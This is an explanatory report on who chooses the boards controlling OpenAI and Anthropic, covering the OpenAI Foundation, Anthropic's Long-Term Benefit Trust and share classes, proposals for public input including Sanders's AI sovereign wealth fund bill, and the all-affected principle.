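# Public and Electoral Input into the Boards of Nonprofit and Public-Benefit Bodies That Control AI Companies

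## Who chooses the boards that control AI companies now?

Small bodies with public missions can appoint most or all of the directors at OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, can appoint and remove every director of the company that makes ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of up to five people, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. No electorate outside the two organisations chose any of the people who hold these powers or can vote them out.

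Both bodies say they exist to benefit humanity, so people have begun to ask whether the public should have a say in who sits on them. This could happen in several ways. The public could elect directors, with votes going to a company's users, the citizens of one country or some wider group. Government officials could appoint them. People could be drawn by lot, usually with a balance of ages, sexes and regions, to deliberate or decide. Or the board could consult the public and make the decision itself. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a public director, meaning one whom the public elects or whom a government or community body picks on its behalf.

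A board is the group of directors with legal authority over an organisation. Directors leave daily management to executives, but they hire and can dismiss the chief executive, and they must approve the largest decisions. Whoever chooses the directors therefore indirectly influences who runs the company.

### The legal forms

In an ordinary company the stockholders elect the directors, with votes in proportion to their shares. The same is true of startups, with fewer people involved. According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), venture capital firms usually insist on board seats in return for their money, often hold most of the votes, and use the board to influence who manages the company and whether to sell it.

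A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders to elect its directors. It can earn money, but it must spend that money on its stated purpose and cannot pay out profits to owners. Some nonprofits have members with a legal right to vote for the board. Donating to a charity or supporting it does not by itself give someone this right, even if the charity calls them a member. Where there are no voting members, the sitting directors usually choose their own successors, an arrangement called a self-perpetuating board. Such boards are common among American charities. Outsiders cannot buy control of them, but they can also go on for decades answering to nobody outside except the state attorney general, who enforces a charity's obligations on the public's behalf.

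A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with stockholders, usually chartered in Delaware, that differs from an ordinary company in what its directors must weigh. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the directors' duty as balancing stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

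Stockholders choose the directors of a public-benefit corporation (PBC), as they do in an ordinary corporation. In its 2023 explanation of its own structure, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic acknowledged that the PBC form permits directors to consider the public, but that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Customers and suppliers can at least negotiate price and terms with a company, but the general public, which an AI disaster might harm, has no contract to negotiate.

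Anthropic designed its trust to fill that gap. In an ordinary trust, the trustees hold property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can take them to court. The trustees of a purpose trust instead hold property to advance a stated aim, in this case the one in Anthropic's charter, so there are no beneficiaries to sue them. John Morley, a Yale law professor who helped design the trust, and his co-authors wrote that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The passage, quoted in the critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), does not mention members of the public, for whose long-term benefit the trust exists.

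In all these forms, a director owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, to the organisation and its purpose, not to whoever chose the director. A director elected by the trust is therefore not its delegate, and the same would be true of a director elected by the public.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is still controlled by one. In October 2025, after reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of the equity and keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. A 26% stake would not ordinarily be enough to elect a whole board, but the Foundation has special voting rights, so investors can own most of OpenAI Group and elect none of its directors.

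The OpenAI Foundation's board appears to be self-perpetuating, meaning that its directors choose new directors. When the Foundation added a director in September 2026, it announced the appointment in its own name and did not mention voting members, outside electors or a term length. The directors can also remove one of their own, as they did in November 2023 when they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. The September announcement did not include the exact voting rules, which would be in the Foundation's bylaws.

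In July 2026 OpenAI named David Vélez, who founded and runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY, as directors. Each joined the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said that their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people. Dina took the choice as a sign that OpenAI was preparing for public investors, since Bloomberg had reported a possible listing as soon as 2027. That inference rests on timing and the two men's careers, but it is reasonable. If it is right, the men were chosen for experience that helps the company attract investors, and they now also sit on the board of the charity that supervises the company on behalf of everyone else.

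The Foundation's directors can remove a company director, but shared seats weaken this power because people who sit on both boards would be voting on a colleague or on themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax and nonprofit law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out grants. Overlap also has a benefit, since a director who attends the company's meetings learns things that a separate supervisor would find out only by knowing to ask.

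In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board. He is also an observer on the company's board, without a vote. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human interests, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. The Foundation chose him, and its announcement records no nomination by the government, so his government post does not make him a public director.

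Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board that covers the company's safety practices too. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and even halt the release of a model that already meets the company's own thresholds. As Stokel-Walker describes the usual process, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee members who can halt a release are Foundation directors, chosen the same way as Vélez and Vince.

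### Anthropic

Anthropic has always been a company with investors, not a nonprofit, and it gave a trust part of the stockholders' power to elect directors. The idea appeared in the documents for its first large financing in 2021, under the name Long-Term Benefit Committee. In 2023 the company amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold. The share of directors the trust could elect was to grow in stages and reach a majority within four years.

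Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, it said that the trustees select new colleagues "in consultation with Anthropic". It is hard to tell from outside how much influence this gives the company. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, as the company repeated in July when the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve (Anthropic, 2026).

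Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who would go on to choose most of the company's board, and the trustees have since chosen new trustees themselves. Only one of the original five remains, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the others as of October: Bernanke, Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

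Two of these moves bear on how independent such a body can be. Cuéllar went from overseeing the company to working for it as an executive. This may not have influenced anything he did as a trustee, but cooling-off rules exist to prevent such moves. Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of Anthropic's original trustees. He stepped down in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, according to a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Insiders chose him for both controlling bodies. Insiders can choose well, but Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that picking five people for such a job is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

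The trustees' main power is to elect directors, and in early October 2026 they had not fully used it. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), describes the charter as it stood before the listing. Holders of common stock elected two of the seven directors, the chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The trust could elect the other four, a majority, but had filled only three of those seats, with Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. Under the charter, the chief executive could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

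The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, even with all four seats full, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) points out. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to do it, or replace unwilling ones, and the board would then have to vote. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, and that they would be concerned with long-range questions such as whether the company evaluates new models carefully for catastrophic risks. The trust gets advance notice of certain steps, which by loops's reading include a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. This notice presumably gives the trust time to act through its directors.

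Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. According to the prospectus, the trust keeps its power to elect and remove a majority of the directors through Class T stock, which carries no economic rights and no vote on general stockholder matters. A single new Class F share gives the Founder LLC, a company formed by seven of Anthropic's founders, 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the seven decides how to vote that share, so four of them can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) notes.

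The founders' individual shares add to their voting power. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), these shares give each founder about 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, which adds about 11% for the seven together. Investors who bought Class A shares on the stock exchange get one vote per share and cannot outvote the founders in an election even if they all vote the same way. Employees other than the founders hold a class that votes only on a few limited matters, and strategic business partners mostly hold a class with no vote.

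Anyone may buy shares in a "public" company, but that gives the public at large no standing, and at Anthropic it gives the people who buy shares very little. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement of an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). According to the same report, once most of the founders have gone and their special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, a device that companies once used to slow down hostile takeovers.

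The trust's security depends on who can change it. In 2023, Anthropic said the trustees could agree a change with the company's board or with the other stockholders, and that it expected most adjustments to happen that way. Under a "failsafe", a large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust's power grows, but Anthropic gave no figures. The 2024 essay on the trust pointed to this and argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

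The charter itself is more reassuring. In the version before the listing, loops found no clause that lets stockholders override the trust, and the trust had to agree before its special stock could be converted into ordinary stock. The failsafe must therefore be in the trust agreement. When loops wrote, that agreement was not public, and neither was a voting agreement that apparently also binds the trust. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now needs substantial agreement from several parties. Who can use the failsafe still depends largely on whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards the stockholders' supermajority. If it does, nobody can use the failsafe without the founders, and the founders already have more than half the votes they need to use it themselves.

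### Companies with no such body

The other large American developers have no foundation or trust in this role. Elon Musk's xAI merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and SpaceX's stock market listing then concentrated power with Musk, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta are ordinary corporations. Their stockholders elect the whole board, and the founders hold shares with extra votes that decide most contests. Stockholders who object to a policy can raise it at the annual meeting, where they usually lose. Activists at Meta tried this for years over children's safety, and the company resisted until August 2026, when it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject. These companies have no board seats with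 a public mission, which is a large part of why the debate about public input has focused on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The appointment rules side by side

| Body | Who appoints | Who removes | Length of term | The public's role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation board | Sitting directors, on the available evidence | Sitting directors, as with Altman in 2023 | The September 2026 announcement gives none | No vote; attorneys general enforce the charity's duties |
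| OpenAI Group board | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation | Subject to removal by the Foundation | None |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees, in consultation with Anthropic; the company's board chose the first five | Sitting trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague | One year | None |
| Anthropic board, four Class T seats | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Three years, staggered, once the founders' special share lapses | None |
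| Anthropic board, other three seats | Stockholders, with 50.1% of votes in the founders' hands | Stockholders, on the same votes | Three years, staggered, once the founders' special share lapses | Anyone can buy voting shares, but not enough to outvote the founders |

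## What public say over these boards has been promised or proposed?

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic votes for the people who control them, and the ideas for changing that differ mainly in how much power they would give outsiders. Consultation gives them the least, because the board still decides. A standing advisory council is more awkward to ignore because it gives its views regularly, though the directors can still ignore it. A right to nominate gives outsiders more power, because whoever makes the appointment must choose from their list. Appointment by a public body takes the choice away from insiders altogether, and an election gives it to voters, who can also remove the director at the next one.

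The influence of a public seat also depends on which board it is on. A director on Anthropic's board has one of seven votes. A trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust has one of five votes on who fills four of those seven seats, so a public trustee could have more influence than a public director. Most of the detailed proposals concern the company's board or do not involve a board.

### Altman's elected board

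In 2016 Sam Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was working out how "wide swaths of the world" could vote for the members of a new governance board. If he were not involved, he said, he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" None of the proposals that followed, from OpenAI's advisers, outside researchers and a US senator, includes an election.

Altman described a plan, but he did not say who would vote, when it would happen or what powers the new board would have. He may not have meant seats on OpenAI's own board. *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*, in The New Atlantis, interprets the remark as referring to a board for AI in general, which could exist while OpenAI's directors continued to choose their own successors.

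By 2023 his answer had changed. When an interviewer pressed him on how society as a whole could set the rules for AI, he imagined representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions writing a governing document. It would set out what AI systems should do, should not do and should never touch, and developers such as OpenAI would follow it. The New Atlantis article treats this as a version of the 2016 idea, in which people would vote. But the 2023 proposal would not require any change to who sits on a board, since a company can follow rules written by governments whoever its directors are.

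In a 2024 op-ed summarised by Fortune (2024), Altman proposed that the world establish models for setting norms on AI, and gave as one example ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. He called finding the right decision-making body important, but his "bottom line" was that democratic AI was ahead of authoritarian AI because the American political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics. He used "democratic" more to describe the country the companies worked in than how their directors were chosen.

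OpenAI meanwhile kept choosing its own directors. In May 2024 it announced a new safety committee. In *Sam Altman, then and now*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus compared the announcement with the 2016 remark and asked what had happened to the "wide swaths of the world". Weeks before the op-ed, OpenAI had appointed a retired army general, Paul Nakasone, to that committee. Ten years after the interview, no outside electorate has chosen an OpenAI director.

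### The Nonprofit Commission

OpenAI did organise a consultation. In April 2025, six months before its restructuring, it convened a commission to advise on the future of its nonprofit. The five who signed the final report included Dolores Huerta, the veteran labour organiser. OpenAI asked them how its philanthropy could "address long-term systemic issues". That question was about spending money, but the commissioners also partly addressed who should hold power.

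The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) spent three months hearing from more than 500 people and 100 organisations in labour, business, religion, education, health and civil rights, through written requests for information, roundtables and sessions led by community groups. The commissioners chose whom to meet, and OpenAI gave them access to its most senior researchers. They wrote that the organisations represent over seven million Americans, but that figure doesn't count how many people expressed a view. The listening sessions they quoted were mostly with Californian groups. They acknowledged that AI is a global matter and explained that they had started in the communities where their own roots were deepest. This was a sensible way to advise a charity on grants in three months, but it is thin evidence of what humanity, the nonprofit's stated beneficiary, wants.

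Two of the ten recommendations concern governance. The third calls for a nonprofit board whose highest loyalty is to the public mission, guaranteed funding from the company, stronger rules on conflicts of interest, and continued oversight by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The tenth is that the nonprofit set up regular channels for community feedback, record how public input changes what it does, and give people ways to dissent. It also calls for "advisory structures" and staff that reflect the people the nonprofit claims to serve. Elsewhere the commissioners suggested regional hubs of local institutions that would help set funding priorities, and wanted community organisers in the nonprofit's "staffing and leadership".

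Some of the people the commissioners met wanted the public to have more say. One listening session in Southern California asked OpenAI to help communities "meaningfully govern" how it distributes resources. A participant in the Inland Empire, the region east of Los Angeles, thought the nonprofit's job was to "shift the center of power". But none of the ten recommendations lets anyone outside OpenAI nominate, appoint or elect a director. The commissioners relied instead on the attorneys general, whose oversight they saw as giving democratic accountability legal force. They ran a consultation, and the most they asked for was an advisory council. They acknowledged the weakness of this approach, reporting that people had told them consultation "too often arrives after decisions are made" and that some communities had doubted the Commission's own process.

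OpenAI's board thanked the commissioners in a short statement, called the contributions "valuable input" and promised to keep "listening, learning, and building in partnership" with communities. It did not address any of the ten recommendations specifically and made no commitment on advisory structures or board seats. The commissioners had hoped for an independent report card after a year that could assess, among other things, whether "community governance existed as a structure with consequence". A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI added the heads of two banks to its boards.

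### Shared Code

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes designs that AI companies could adopt voluntarily. Nathan Schneider, who studies media at the University of Colorado Boulder, wrote it with Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein of the Project, which works on public participation in technology. They call Anthropic's trust "a promising early step" but consider its strength under shareholder pressure unproven.

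The design closest to a public director is a stakeholder council, a rotating group of experts and members of the public. Companies would send it their most divisive questions. The council could gather views from around the world, with AI tools to help sort them, then deliberate and put proposals to the board. The proposal connects the council to citizens' assemblies, whose members organisers usually choose by lot. The council could work under a contract with the company, or it could hold a seat on the company's board. The contract model resembles the Oversight Board, the panel of appointed experts to which Meta refers disputes. The board seat would extend the German system of giving seats to workers' representatives.

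The same council could therefore fall at very different points on the scale. If its decisions are non-binding and it has no board seat, it is an advisory council. If it has a seat and chooses who fills it, the arrangement is close to appointment by a public body, though the council still has only one vote among several. Much depends on who picks the council's members, which the proposal doesn't specify. It calls for the council to have "meaningful independence from company leadership", but if the company chose the members, the council's seat would effectively be another insider seat.

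Some of the other designs are less public than they sound. The "evaluation juries" that would judge when an AI system's social effects had become unacceptable would be made up of specialists, who would give each test result a severity score. Giving employees votes would shift power within the company rather than to the public. The paper's example is the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks, which created employee stock with ten times the usual votes when it went public in 2021, so employees would probably come to control the board over time. According to the paper, though, staff may lack the information they need, and people with a lot of money at stake cannot always be relied on to act in the public interest.

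Two further designs protect a mission without giving the public a seat. A perpetual purpose trust can own a company to serve a stated aim, as one now does with the clothing firm Patagonia. A golden share gives an outside organisation the right to stop particular violations of the mission but no other control over the company. That would suit a public that wants to prevent a few things without supervising the rest, provided it had some say over the organisation holding the share. A purpose trust usually needs a company with income, which the leading AI developers have lacked, and it is hard to introduce once powerful investors have settled into a different structure. Anthropic's stock market listing has added a large new group of investors.

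### Public money and public votes

In 2026 politicians approached the question through ownership. In June President Donald Trump floated letting "the American public" become a partner in AI companies. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, reported that White House officials had been discussing this with Altman for more than a year. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to the government, and a fund would pass some of the returns to Americans. OpenAI had already proposed a "public wealth fund". The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* covers a range of similar industry proposals, including a basic income and funds that hold stakes in AI firms.

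These plans offer the public a share of the money, which does not come with a vote and may even work against public control. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. The Associated Press reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, met Altman and that the two remained far apart on the size of a public stake. Sanders thought people like Altman and Trump might "buy off the public" with 5% of profits. He wanted half the stock and the votes that came with it.

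### How the Sanders bill would work

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, advanced robotics, or developing and selling models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. That includes OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as chip makers and data centre owners.

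Each company would pay a one-time tax in newly issued stock, set so that the US Treasury ended up holding 50% of its equity. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, shows how this would dilute existing investors. A company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more and give them all to the Treasury, so an investor with 10 of the original shares would go from owning 10% of the company to owning 5%. Stock issued later, including stock for employees, would trigger the tax again, so the public's half would never shrink. The company would have to issue the shares even if its own charter forbade it.

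The stock would go into a fund that Sanders values at about $7 trillion. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year, around $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 per American. The fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends, but Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate its seven commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for the chair and for the seats reserved for labour, AI expertise, and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would draw up those for the vice-chair and the seats reserved for fund management and privacy. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party.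 They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

In his summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders describes the nominees as coming from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress". But under the bill, the lists would come from the leaders of the majority in each chamber, and the minority would have no list of its own. For five of the seven seats, those leaders would have to consult the senior member of each party on a relevant committee. If one party held the presidency and both chambers, it would control the lists, the nominations and the confirmations. The limit of four members from any one party would keep its members out of the other three seats, but it would still decide who filled them.

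Under the bill's conflict-of-interest rules, commissioners could not hold a stake in a covered company, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job or board seat at one for five years after leaving the commission. Anthropic's trustees also hold no equity in the company, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to restrict the jobs that members of its controlling body may take after they leave. A five-year bar like the bill's would have stopped Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from leaving the trust to become an Anthropic executive.

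The Commission would also have to put directors on each company's board, as many as the Commission's shares entitled it to elect. Under ordinary law these directors would owe their loyalty to the company, but the bill would require them to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". This would override the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests. Nobody could sue the Commission's directors for advancing those goals or challenge a decision of the whole board on that ground.

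If every share voted, the Commission's half of the votes would let it block the other stockholders, but it would need some of their support to win a contested vote. This fits Sanders's aim, which Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes him describing to reporters as the ability "to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. Many stockholders do not vote, however, so the Commission would often have a majority of the votes cast.

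This ranks as appointment by a public body on the scale of public power. Americans would elect the president and Congress, who would choose the commissioners, and the commissioners would choose the directors. Sanders told reporters that the commissioners' decisions would be "accountable to the public", and the Commission would have to publish its votes at least every quarter. The bill also requires a yearly report on what commissioners do as directors of AI companies, even though it bars commissioners from those boards. The drafters presumably meant the directors whom the Commission designates. As written, the bill gives those directors no clear duty to report to the public.

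The Foundation's board and Anthropic's trust would continue to choose their own members. The bill bypasses both bodies, and its effect on their powers depends on a few words about classes of stock.

### What the levy would do to the special shares

The companies would have to hand over new stock in "exact proportion" to what already exists, "including by class of interest". The bill defines a corporation's equity as stock, with no exception for stock that carries voting rights but no financial rights. The bill does not mention the shares that elect Anthropic's and OpenAI's directors, so the effects below are inferences from its wording and from public accounts of how the two companies work.

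Class T stock elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. A levy on every class of stock would put half of the Class T shares in the fund, giving the trust and the Commission equal votes in that class. Neither could then elect or remove any of the four directors without the other, so the trust would lose the power to act alone that makes it a controlling body. Under Delaware's usual rule, a sitting director stays until a successor is elected, so a disagreement would keep the current directors in place and leave any vacant seat unfilled.

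The founders would lose more. They hold about 61% of the general vote, including the 50.1% that comes with their special Class F share. If the levy created a second Class F share and the two split the 50.1%, the founders' total would fall to about 30.5% and the Commission would hold 50%. The founders could match that only by winning over every other voting stockholder, so in most years the Commission would choose the remaining three directors. It would then have three seats of its own and a veto over changes to the other four. If the charter gives each Class F share a fixed 50.1%, two such shares cannot coexist unless the charter is rewritten.

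For OpenAI, the result depends on the source of the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors. If that power belongs to a special class of stock, the Commission would get half of that class, and the Foundation would face the same deadlock as Anthropic's trust. If the charter or a contract gives the power to the Foundation by name, the Foundation would still appoint the whole board, even though its equity would fall from 26% to 13%. Like OpenAI's investors today, the Commission could then fill only the seats its shares entitled it to, so it might own half of the company and elect no directors.

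A separate part of the bill could disrupt both boards sooner. It would require AI companies to separate from other businesses within 90 days, and would bar them from sharing any officer or director with an organisation that is not itself a covered AI company. Read literally, this would end the overlap between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, unless the Foundation also counted as an AI company. It would also force David Vélez to choose between OpenAI Group and Nubank, and Vas Narasimhan between Anthropic and Novartis. The bill would also forbid any entity engaged in another business to hold an AI company, so the Foundation could keep its shares only if its grant-making did not count as a business.

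The drafters may not have intended any of this. The overlap rule seems aimed at conglomerates such as Google's parent, and the class-by-class levy at founders with extra votes. A bill meant to strengthen public control would need a clause on what happens to the two bodies that already have a public mission.

### The critics and the bill's answers

The American Action Forum's main objection is that the government would use its seats for political agendas and companies would use them to get favours, such as rules that keep new competitors out. Firms selling to AI companies might start to care more about their relationship with the White House than about the quality of their products. The other directors might also change their votes for fear of retaliation.

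The bill's party limit, protection from dismissal, conflict rules and published votes would make it harder for a president to give orders directly. They would not make the goals neutral, because someone has to decide what worker welfare requires when a company wants to release a product that replaces workers. Sanders has said that commissioners could work to stop decisions that would lead to widespread job losses, which he sees as the purpose of the bill. Making commissioners harder for a president to remove also leaves unhappy voters less able to do anything about them, a drawback the bill's supporters overlook. Fear of retaliation among the other directors is a real problem that the bill does not address, since publishing the Commission's votes does not protect anyone who votes against it.

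The second objection is that the same owner would be represented on the boards of rival companies. American antitrust law generally forbids one person to be a director of two competitors, because competitors who share directors can easily stop competing. The bill bans the Commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals' competitive conduct, or in any way that has that effect. The Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every government director has the same goals. The Commission could name different people to each board, but the bill does not require it to. The ban applies to the Commission's use of its shareholder rights and does not clearly extend to how its directors behave in the boardroom.

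The ban on coordinating competitors is also a problem for the bill's supporters. In his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Bernie Sanders says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". The obvious way to slow AI down is to vote for the same limits at every leading company, since a company that stopped alone would fall behind. Such votes might well count as coordinating competitors. The more strictly a court read the ban, the better the ban would answer the Forum, but the less useful the public's half of the votes would be for a general slowdown.

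Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, support public ownership and argue that its critics are asking the wrong question. For them, what matters is whether the public will have a meaningful say while a few companies remake work and public debate. They also criticise the Trump administration for taking stakes in other companies, including 10% of the chip maker Intel, with little or no public debate. That criticism is fair, but it does not settle whether a stake gives the public a say. Much depends on the details. Under the Sanders bill, the same 50% stake could bring several board seats at Anthropic and possibly none at OpenAI.

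### Where the bill stands

The Senate sent the bill, S. 4825, to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. BillTrack50's legislation-tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), listed one sponsor and no further action as of mid-August. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The Congressional Research Service noted that if it passed, the companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

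Sanders has moved on to a broader campaign. In early December 2026 he declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. In 2027 he plans to reintroduce a different bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Axios reporting in HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*.

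## Do the people affected by AI have a claim to choose these boards?

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He had also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions about AI. He gave this as one reason he had always argued for regulation (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*), but he did not offer anyone a vote at Anthropic.

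He has kept to that position. In September 2026 he told CNN that the technology "belongs to all of us" and called for a better balance between government oversight and private control, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) reports that he wrote in November that people should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or safety. He was answering rivals who accused him of wanting to hand human free will over to AI, not discussing boards. But the principle is still awkward for a company whose trustees choose most of its directors and their own successors.

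The public does not elect the directors of most companies, and few people feel wronged by that. Anyone who thinks AI is different has to explain what gives the public a right to choose these boards. That question is separate from whether a board answerable to the public would make better decisions, because people can have a right to a say and use it badly.

### The all-affected principle

The most direct argument is that people should share in making the decisions that affect them, which political theorists call the all-affected principle. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law that what touches everyone must have everyone's approval. The modern version comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He thought this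 was probably the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find.

Dahl was writing about governments, so applying his principle to OpenAI or Anthropic requires extending it to companies, as most of the theorists in Fung and Gray's collection do. The risks of AI make this extension look reasonable. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to International Business Times Australia. Outsiders can dispute the number, but Anthropic can hardly claim that its decisions concern no one else while it employs him to work on the problem.

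Dahl raised problems with the principle almost as soon as he had stated it. A city's decisions on schools and zoning affect different people, so each decision might need its own electorate. People who pay more tax have more at stake in tax policy and might claim more votes. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

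The claim also faces a logical difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy explains. Suppose OpenAI's board is deciding whether to release a model that would put many translators out of work. The translators' lives will change only if the board releases it. If only people whose situation changes count as affected, nobody can draw up the list of voters until the decision is made, and the decision may depend on who votes.

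Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, avoids the circle by counting everyone whom a decision could possibly affect. He concludes that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every such decision. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who buys a candy bar could have sent the money to a poor person in South Asia, who would therefore be entitled to a say in the purchase. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and that the principle then cannot draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose. The political theorist Sarah Song also thinks the principle implies that virtually everyone in the world should be included, but she takes this as a reason to doubt it and to keep the boundaries of democracy at the borders of the state.

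The danger that OpenAI might pose to the world is not a reason to open AI boards in particular to public choice. Letting the whole world elect OpenAI's board may not sound absurd to someone who believes in that danger, but the same reasoning would let the whole world elect the boards of Nvidia and every large oil company, as well as the US Congress.

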